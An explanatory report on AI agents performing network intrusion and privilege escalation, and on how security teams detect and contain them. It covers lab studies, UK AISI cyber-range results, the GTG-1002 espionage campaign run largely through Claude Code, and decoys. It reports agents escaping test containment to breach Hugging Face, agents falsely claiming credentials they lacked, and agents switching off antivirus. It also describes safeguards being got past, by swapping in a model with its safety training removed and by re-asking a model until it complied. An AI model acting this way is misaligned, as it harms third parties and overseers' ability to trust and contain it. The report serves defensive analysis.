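Real attempts are seldom independent, however, because a step often fails for a reason that will still be there next time. If the 30% means that three companies in ten have left a certain flaw open, an intruder who tries that flaw ten times at one company still has only a 30% chance of success. Trying ten machines may not help either if the same update tool has patched them all. Trying ten different methods comes closer to independence than repeating one method ten times. A failure can also lower the odds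 of the next attempt, if the account locks after several wrong passwords, or raise them, if an error message reveals what went wrong.

Each failure can also raise an alert. Lindemulder and Kosinski list a surge in failed logins among the signs of attempted escalation. Even a small chance of detection per failure adds up over a long path. The table assumes that successful steps raise no alert and that an alert leads to containment before the next try, ending the intrusion.

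| Chance that a failed try leads to containment | Success at one step, up to ten tries | Success at all four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 89% |
| 10% | 80% | 42% |
| 50% | 46% | 5% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why mediocre detection is worth having if someone acts on the alerts quickly. The benefit disappears if an alert sits in an overloaded queue, or if planted text causes a triage agent to close it.

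### When an AI agent runs the search

Attackers automated parts of this search long before language models. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, but it can use only the routes its author foresaw. If a program returns an error that a script wasn't written to handle, the script stops or continues without adjusting. A person can work out what the error means, but takes longer and can follow only a few leads at once.

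An intrusion agent can interpret unfamiliar output and use it to choose its next step. Nie and colleagues describe agents for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. These agents may have to choose tools, interpret results and adapt to failed attempts. Some security agents also record what they have scanned and which ideas failed, and can return to an earlier point when a route leads nowhere. In the graph model, this makes ten attempts by an agent more like ten different methods than ten repetitions of one. Xu and colleagues write that agents can already be used to build fully automated attack chains, but this does not show how often such chains succeed against a defended network.

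An attacker can also run many agents at once. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, a copy of a press release from a large security company, says that attackers are automating reconnaissance and other work to run attacks in parallel. This undermines the assumption that defenders can contain an attack before the next attempt. If ten agents each make one attempt at the same moment, with a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is about 52%. The chance that at least one agent gets through is still about 97%, because all ten finish before anyone can respond, so an alert can help only with the later steps of the attack.

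An attacker's AI agent that misreads an error may repeat a step that cannot work and create more alerts than a careful person would. Defenders can also mislead agents with planted text, and some have begun to do so.

### Movement that looks like ordinary work

The retry calculation is valid only if failures are visible. An intruder with a valid credential may not fail, because the system is designed to accept the right password. The intruder can also use the remote-access tools already on the machine, which MITRE notes can be stealthier than installing new ones. EDR then has no malicious file to detect, and the log records a known user opening a permitted system.

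Such credentials are common in serious intrusions. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity, a broad category that includes stolen credentials, played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. The report covers more than 750 cases, and in 87% of them the attacker's activity crossed more than one area, such as employees' machines and cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). These cases do not represent all attacks, because they were serious enough for an organisation to call in outside help, and the company called in sells security products.

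AI-run intrusions use valid credentials too. MITRE's catalogue includes a campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attacker used harvested credentials to log in to victims' databases and logging systems. Access to logging systems is especially worrying for a SOC that relies on AI, because a defence agent works from the evidence those systems hold.

In the five-node example, B's password works on a computer that B shares, B logs in to a server that B looks after, and B's account changes a setting in a program that B manages. Each event would look normal to an analyst. The first clearly odd event is the administrator's account being used from the booking server, and by then the intruder controls the network.

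Defenders therefore look for valid logins that do not fit the account's usual pattern. MITRE suggests watching for logins at unusual times, or from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. Neither sign would expose an intruder who works through A's computer during office hours. Service accounts are easier to monitor because programs behave more regularly than people. A service account deserves attention if it suddenly logs in the way a person would. Accounts of former employees are a particular risk because no owner is left to notice strange activity.

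Axelsson's base-rate problem limits all these checks. In a company whose employees log in 20,000 times a day, a rule might flag any account that opens a machine for the first time. If the rule flags ten logins by an intruder and 1% of the legitimate logins, the SOC gets 210 alerts, of which about 5% are real. The other 200 come from people who changed teams, covered for a colleague or replaced a laptop. All 210 alerts show a valid account name, so a defence agent that can only search the logs can't use the name to tell which logins are the intruder's.

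## What AI agents have achieved in privilege escalation

An intrusion agent that keeps trying new routes could, in theory, reach an administrator's account even if most of its attempts fail. Researchers have tested this on single machines and on simulated company networks, and the agents' results improved quickly in 2026. In April, one model took over a simulated, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, a newer model took over a better protected one in every attempt.

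These rates depend heavily on what the agent starts with, how much help it gets and whether anyone tries to stop it, which almost nobody did in the tests. Real intrusions have to get past defenders, but most public information about them comes from companies with an interest in how they are reported.

### Small models on twelve Linux machines

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested only vertical escalation, so the agent did not have to break in, steal a first password or move to another machine. They set up twelve Linux virtual machines, each with one planted weakness, such as a reused password, a password left in a file or a setting that gave an ordinary user too many rights. The agent started with an ordinary user's login and had 40 rounds to become root, the administrator account with full control of the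 machine.

The researchers were mainly interested in small models that run on a single consumer graphics card. An attacker who runs a model at home does not depend on an AI company, which might refuse the work or notice it and close the account. One small model refused some requests, so the researchers replaced it with a freely available copy with the safety training removed.

The agents received two kinds of help. One was a hint for each machine about where to look, but not how to use what was there. The other was extra software around the model, which made it reason step by step, consult reference guides to known weaknesses, follow a checklist, keep a shorter record of past output, and analyse each result before choosing the next command. The table gives the share of the twelve machines on which each model became root.

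| Model | No help | Hints | Extra software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (small) | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B (small) | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini (cloud) | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o (cloud) | 42% | 67% | – | – |

With both kinds of help, two of the small models succeeded on eight of the twelve machines, up from one, matching GPT-4o with hints. Either kind alone helped them little. A human tester in an earlier study managed 75% without hints and 91% with them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the large American consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing a model on its own understates the danger, which also depends on the software, tools and freedom the model is given. Booz Allen sells security services, but the Linux results support this argument.

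The scores are generous because each model had three runs per machine and needed only one success for the machine to count. A model with a 30% chance of success in each run would score about 66% (1 − 0.7^3). In its best setup, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in only one of three runs on three of the eight machines.

Finding the weakness was harder for the models than exploiting it. Without hints, none of them searched for passwords in files, although human testers do this routinely. The small models also overlooked useful evidence they already had. In 7 of the 12 cases, they located the weakness but then ignored it or failed to exploit it. This explains why the analysis step helped most. With hints, that step alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to 50%. Hints sometimes backfired. The same model once found the right weakness but did not exploit it, because the hint mentioned "bad" programs and the model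 took this as a warning not to trust them.

All these models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher. Probst and colleagues still expected finding weaknesses to remain the main obstacle. They noted that ordinary scanning tools produce information much like their hints, so an attacker could give a small model similar help without involving an expert. Nobody tested that combination here, however, and defenders might detect the scan.

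### Lateral movement with and without an expert's plan

Becoming root on one machine is a single step in a longer intrusion. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested longer chains of steps on a purpose-built Windows network with several machines in separate segments. The agent began on a compromised machine and had to read a protected file elsewhere on the network, which required administrator rights.

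In the easier scenario, an administrator was still logged in to the compromised machine, and the researchers divided the attack into nine tasks. The harder scenario had ten tasks and required several moves between machines. The agent started with administrator rights on one server and had to gain domain administrator rights.

Each model worked in three modes. In the first, an expert supplied the list of tasks and a success test for each. In the second, the agent wrote its own plan. In the third, fully autonomous mode, the agent received only the goal and its starting position, and had to map the network before it could plan. The table shows the number of tasks completed out of the total listed.

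| Model | Easier, expert's plan | Easier, own plan | Easier, autonomous | Harder, expert's plan | Harder, own plan | Harder, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
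| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

With the expert's plan, three models completed the easier attack in 17 to 33 minutes, but none completed the harder one. These are each model's best results from several runs, so a typical run would have gone worse. DeepSeek scored low partly because the company hosting the model kept rejecting the agent's requests.

The number of completed tasks is a weak indicator of whether an agent escalated its privileges or reached its goal. Outside the expert mode, each agent wrote the task list used to grade it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks in one run, but the four it missed included critical ones. It failed to obtain an administrator's credentials and never reached the protected file. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 tasks in its run and also failed to obtain those credentials, but it found another way to the file.

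The judge was a second copy of the model that carried out the attack. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for the runs with an expert's plan, so those figures are the most reliable in the table.

Much of the agents' trouble involved credentials. Several agents carried on as if they had an administrator's password even though every attempt to get one had failed. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials, then tried an old password on a new machine. The machine rejected the password, and the run ended.

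Successful runs in the easier scenario began with the agent switching off the antivirus and monitoring on a machine, which in one case took four attempts. A SOC might well notice an endpoint that stops reporting. Mamun and colleagues did not measure how easily their agents could be detected, but they point out that the records contain several kinds of behaviour that standard security tools look for.

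The researchers compare the agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions. If that is right, these models were more useful to skilled attackers, who can write a good plan once and reuse it, than to beginners, who have no plan to give. However, the models date from late 2025, and later tests have made that conclusion out of date.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four segments. Exploiting its planted chain of weaknesses takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network but is not given a plan.

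The table lists AISI's published results on this and two other ranges. A solve means that the agent reached the final goal.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Solved | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | None |
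| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never | Endpoint protection, nobody responding |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Endpoint protection, nobody responding |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Endpoint protection, nobody responding |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. Those failures are less reassuring than they sound, because an intruder who stalled at that point could still do harm with the access already gained.

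AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten a month earlier. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to solve. Luck could explain the difference in success counts alone, given so few attempts.

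Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that several early comparisons used the weaker of the two Mythos versions, whose abilities were close to those of GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Anthropic's restricted-access programme received the stronger one. A model's test results may therefore be out of date even if its name has not changed.

Every attempt on a range starts with a fresh network, but a failed attempt in a real company may alert the SOC and make the next one harder. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for actions that would have raised alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

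### Cheaper models a few months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it in private, whereas Mythos Preview was available to few people and its maker could monitor how they used it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

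Across its tests, AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. With a seven-month lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview's April abilities around November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and open models may not repeat it on schedule.

Price is a weak barrier. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Built-in refusals were also weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined one of AISI's shorter tasks, and the testers asked again until it agreed.

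The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed The Last Ones by then. A range that every leading model can almost finish no longer shows which is better, so AISI needed a harder one.

In November 2025, AISI estimated from its shorter tasks that the length of security tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The exact rate is uncertain because the tasks are isolated exercises with no defenders, and only six would take a human expert eight hours or more. Still, the trend suggests that the tests of 2024 and 2025 models above understate what an attacker could use at the end of 2026.

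### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted chain of weaknesses. A planted chain guarantees that a way in exists. Without one, a model could fail either because it lacked the skill or because there was nothing to find.

The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The office, management and research systems each had a separate Windows identity system. Administrators had their own protected workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection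 ran on the machines. The agent started with a network connection but no login, and was told only to obtain the credential of the research network's built-in administrator.

Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every run that finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be far above April's three in ten.

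GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

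GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had nearly finished The Last Ones. Following a planted chain evidently does not reliably predict success where nobody has planted one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a separate evaluator, Irregular, also reports a large gap between the generations. The average success rate on a set of complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In a different set of tests, on real software and hardware, neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular rates as elite.

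The result casts doubt on the expectation that finding weaknesses would remain the main obstacle for automated attackers. That expectation came from small models and may still hold for them. Without hints, the Astra models found routes that the network's builders had not put there. Help Net Security quotes AISI describing how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Such behaviour had not appeared on any earlier range.

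Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would face restrictions that these agents did not. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The agent's goal was a credential, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Real users would have made mistakes for the agent to exploit, but their activity would also have given it more to sort through.

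A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login. AISI described the starting point as "assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately. It is still good evidence about what happens after a break-in, because the agents had to get from no account to an administrator's.

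Endpoint protection ran automatically and did not stop the agents, but there was no SOC, and no person or AI investigated alerts. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a working SOC plenty of time to respond if the agent did something visible early on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who says the results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". He adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

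### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by Claude

The best-known real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and that is listed in MITRE's catalogue. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

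Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement and to decide what data to take. Booz Allen's description of the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI" is fair for the volume of work, but people still decided when to escalate, so the AI acted less independently than the percentage suggests.

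Anthropic says Claude identified the accounts with the highest privileges and used stolen credentials to reach internal systems. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders cannot check how much control the attackers gained.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. By its account, the AI's supplier raised the alarm, rather than the victims' own SOCs. An attacker using an open-weight model has no supplier who could raise the alarm.

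Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The Canadian researchers saw much the same problem in their laboratory, where agents acted on credentials they did not have. Two groups with different interests and methods thus found the same weakness in models from the second half of 2025. However, solving Zero Energy required a working credential, and the Astra models obtained one every time, so defenders cannot count on the weakness lasting.

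Other security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let them look for the same attacker or check the story. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first claimed thousands of requests per second and now says thousands of requests, often several per second. The error does not cast doubt on the whole account, but nobody outside the company could have found it from the published evidence.

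Booz Allen mentions another case from mid-August 2026, in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen gives too little detail to compare the two cases.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without an attacker directing them. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of their hacking skills, and they had got past the containment meant to keep them inside the test.

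METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

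OpenAI's staff played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gave the agents a hacking task and started the test, but the agents chose the victim and the means themselves. Some summaries of the incident do not make clear that the agents had been prompted to hack.

Booz Allen says that the intrusion reached a production network (the systems that run a live service) and that the AI "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain". A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack. Booz Allen's has seven, including privilege escalation and lateral movement, and ends with an objective that is typically control of the whole domain. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, which they may have obtained with much less control, so the phrase is weak evidence that they gained the highest privileges. Booz Allen also refers to "an AI model", which obscures the fact that hundreds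 of agents worked together.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that the company found on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, that its own agents had likely carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI was in a far better position than any ordinary SOC to see what its agents were doing, but it learned of their likely role only after Hugging Face had gone public.

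### Tests without defenders, reports from interested parties

AISI reports its agents' failed attempts as well as their successes, so a reader can calculate a success rate, but its tests had no defenders to disable accounts or isolate machines. The incidents involved real organisations with whatever defences they had. But they became public only because somebody noticed them, so the record would omit successful campaigns that went unnoticed and most failed attempts.

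The closest figure to a real-world success rate comes from GTG-1002, which broke into a handful of about thirty targets. The gap between this and Zero Energy's twelve out of twelve cannot be credited to the defenders, because the group used a model more than a year older, had to get in from outside, and attacked a different network each time, whereas AISI's agents attacked the same one repeatedly.

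The organisations behind the reports also have interests that could shape their accounts. Anthropic sells the model that GTG-1002 used, and its account of catching the group advertises both its vigilance and the model's power. OpenAI had to explain an attack by its own agents, for which others might hold it responsible. Booz Allen calls on the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, which the company could be hired to do. AISI sells no product but depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

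A claim is more credible when sources with different interests agree on it. METR's investigation and OpenAI's report both attribute the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it. For GTG-1002, only Anthropic had the full evidence. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign took place and that Claude did much of the work, but the "80% to 90%" figure is Anthropic's own estimate of a share that is hard to measure.

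Neither kind of evidence shows how often an agent gains administrator rights while competent defenders are trying to stop it, which is the figure a SOC would most like to have. The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can get into a live company's network, but a rate can't be calculated from a single case. AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Of these, only endpoint detection was in place in Zero Energy eight months later.

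## Detecting and stopping an autonomous intruder in time

The agents in AISI's tests could take hours over an attack because nobody was trying to stop them. Where a SOC is on duty, the intruder has to gain high privileges before the defenders contain the attack. The defenders need time to detect the intrusion, decide what to do, and act.

### A race of 20 minutes

Suppose an intrusion agent needs five steps of four minutes each to reach an administrator's account, so it will control the network after 20 minutes. At minute 8, after its second step, a rule raises an alert about the machine it is using. If isolating that machine requires an analyst's approval and takes 15 minutes, the defenders contain the agent at minute 23, three minutes too late. If software isolates the machine automatically in one minute, they contain the agent at minute 9, early in its third step.

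The SOC could also stop the agent without automation, by responding faster or slowing the attack. The alert leaves the SOC 12 minutes, so an analyst who responded within ten would have stopped the agent. If better protection of stored passwords stretched each step to six minutes, the agent would need 30 minutes. The alert after two steps would come at minute 12, and even the slow approval would contain the agent at minute 27.

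The table adds two cases in which a fast response fails.

| Case | Detection | Containment | Intruder gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst approves | Minute 8 | Minute 23 | Minute 20 |
| Software acts alone | Minute 8 | Minute 9 | Never |
| Software acts alone, late detection | Minute 21 | Minute 22 | Minute 20 |
| Software acts alone, misses a second foothold | Minute 8 | Minute 9, first machine only | Minute 21 |

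In the third case, the software responds as fast as before, but too late to prevent any of the damage. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to reverse the isolation or create new accounts. Detection can come much later than this. OpenAI, for example, identified its own agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face breach a week after the attack ended.

In the fourth case, the agent uses a stolen password to open a session on a second machine before the alert. The software isolates the first machine at minute 9, and the agent restarts its third step from the second machine. It still needs three four-minute steps, so it gains control at minute 21. The isolation delays it by only one minute, and the SOC may already have marked the incident as contained.

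*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a small laboratory test with five attacking agents in which a second foothold survived. Software cut off three of the agents between 39 and 59 seconds after each received a planted credential, but the other two kept their access. None reached the protected records, partly because they kept requesting an address that did not exist.

Skilled intruders prepare such footholds deliberately. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes spies who install malware on routers and similar devices, which usually cannot run EDR. The malware often survives a restart and a normal clean-up. One family has stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly delete logs after 90. Once the logs are gone, defenders can't see how the intruder got in, so they can't be sure they have closed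 every route.

### How fast real intrusions move

Companies that investigate break-ins publish timings from their own cases, but they measure different intervals. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest (2026), a company that sells automated security operations, both report "breakout time", which CrowdStrike defines as the time from initial access to lateral movement onto another system. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time from initial access to data theft. Kutscher reports how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another, and how long intruders remain before anyone detects them. The table shows their figures for 2025.

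| Source | What the clock measures | Figure | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Initial access to lateral movement, criminal groups | 29 minutes on average | 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | Initial access to lateral movement | 34 minutes on average | 4 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | Initial access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | – |
| Kutscher | Initial access to hand-off to a second group | 22 seconds (median) | – |
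| Kutscher | Start of intrusion to detection | 14 days (median) | – |

None of these measurements ends when the intruder gains administrator rights. Breakout is usually only one step towards those rights, so the average intruder in the first two rows is slower than the hypothetical agent, which takes control of the whole network in 20 minutes.

SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* gives the 72-minute figure for only the fastest quarter of intrusions, compared with 285 minutes the year before. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* explains that the 22-second figure applies only to the 9% of Mandiant's investigations that involved one group handing off access to another. The interval is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. Kutscher therefore advises SOCs to treat routine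 malware alerts as urgent, which is a problem if a triage agent has learned to rank them low.

The 14-day median matters more for most organisations. In half of Mandiant's cases, the intruder had been present for at least that long, so a 15-minute approval would hardly have affected the outcome. The median for espionage was 122 days. Only 52% of the organisations detected the intrusion before someone else told them. Palo Alto Networks often found afterwards that the logs had contained the evidence, but that defenders had to piece it together from disconnected sources during the attack. Many of the organisations ran 50 or more security products.

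Language models may not be ready to piece together the steps of an attack. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security vendor Simbian tested 11 models in April on finding chains of attack steps in realistic telemetry, and none passed. Simbian set the pass mark itself, and stronger models have come out since.

Some intruders don't need to escalate privileges. Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, found that 47% of the incidents ReliaQuest investigated began with high-privilege access. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone into giving up their accounts. The group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes, because the stolen account could already open the files.

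Figures for response times are weaker than those for attacks. ReliaQuest says that organisations can contain a threat in 4 minutes with AI and automation, compared with "up to 16 hours" manually, but also gives 16 hours as the average in the same press release. A year earlier, it gave 6.3 hours for response without automation. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the two figures probably cover different customers or kinds of incident. ReliaQuest sells the automation and does not report in its announcement how many of the four-minute containments were applied to the wrong target.

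The vendors also disagree about how much AI contributes to attackers' speed. ReliaQuest attributes much of that speed to AI and automation together. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The figures above therefore mostly describe human attackers using good scripts, and are little evidence of how intrusion agents perform.

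Laboratory tests suggest that real agents are faster than the invented one, which took 20 minutes. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) summarises 951 attack runs by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys to detect intruders. Ten AI models attacked a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and gained administrator rights in 14 minutes on average. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) instead describes the 14 minutes as the time the top models took to reach a first critical action, so weaker models may have needed longer. Real networks are also larger and messier than the simulated account, so attacks on them may take longer.

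### What a valid password does not hide

An intruder with an employee's real password leaves records that each look legitimate, but the SOC can still examine the order of the events and how quickly they follow one another.

Suppose someone uses a programmer's cloud account to list every stored password it can access, read a dozen of them, switch to a different role and then edit the rules that determine who is an administrator. The programmer may have permission for each action and may have done each before, but never all four within ten minutes. A rule that detects this sequence can raise an alert even if nobody has discovered that the programmer's password was stolen. Kutscher recommends this kind of detection over lists of known malicious files and addresses, because attackers now change their files and addresses quickly. The warning signs include bulk requests and unusual use of the tokens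 that connect online services.

Speed is a useful signal because software works faster than people. CrowdStrike describes criminals who hijacked a company's paid access to language models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, or roughly 1,600 a second. No employee works that fast, but a company's own scripts and AI agents might, so a high rate is poor evidence of an intruder even though it is good evidence of a machine. AI agents now trigger leads for CrowdStrike's threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate that people do. A lead is only activity that deserves a closer look, and CrowdStrike does not state how many of these agents were customers' own.

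An intrusion agent can avoid a rate alarm by pausing between requests, but this slows it down. If each step took 15 minutes instead of four, the agent in the example would need 75 minutes to gain control. The same alert after two steps would come at minute 30, and even with the slow approval, defenders would contain the agent at minute 45. A rate alarm can therefore help defenders even if it never goes off.

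### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Security companies also call it a canary or, if it is a whole system, a honeypot. Because legitimate users should never touch it, a well-placed decoy should cause almost no false alarms, so it largely avoids the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. It also works against an intruder with a valid account, and the alert shows which account was used.

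In Tracebit's 951 runs, decoys raised an alert before the agent's first critical action in 95.9% of those that ended in compromise. The median warning time was 8 minutes. Cox calls this "an uncomfortably short window", and it would usually be too short for the SOC that needs 15 minutes for approval. A response that takes one minute would usually come in time.

A decoy won't expose an intruder that has no reason to touch it. Ghifiardi gave a small model access to a simulated records service where one page revealed a real, working key, and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In both runs with decoys, the model took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests without opening a decoy.

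Ghifiardi then put a fake key on the page that had revealed the real one, so that the agent would find the decoy where it was looking for a way in. Another small model attacked the service 20 times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed, no decoy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
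| Page reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the weakness prevented the theft with or without a decoy. The decoy helped by identifying the attacker, which matters because an intruder who fails here will try somewhere else. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the service refused the attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker logged in to a decoy, while a legitimate program running alongside it completed all 100 of its requests. However, the service was artificial, and the models were far smaller than those that solved AISI's ranges.

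Larger research systems differ in the same way. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites one that leads agents step by step into a fake machine, and reports no real break-in on 15 tasks. Another system, which places decoy addresses beside the vulnerable one, reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

The assumption that legitimate users leave decoys alone also becomes less safe as companies employ AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating contact with a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an intrusion, and cutting off only that client for a limited time, in this case 15 minutes, to keep disruption low if the client is legitimate.

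### A decoy that makes the intruder's model refuse

A decoy normally only warns defenders. In July 2026, Tracebit tested whether a decoy could also stop an attack if it contained text likely to trigger the safety training or filter of the intruder's AI model. Malware authors had already used this trick to stop defenders' AI tools from examining their files.

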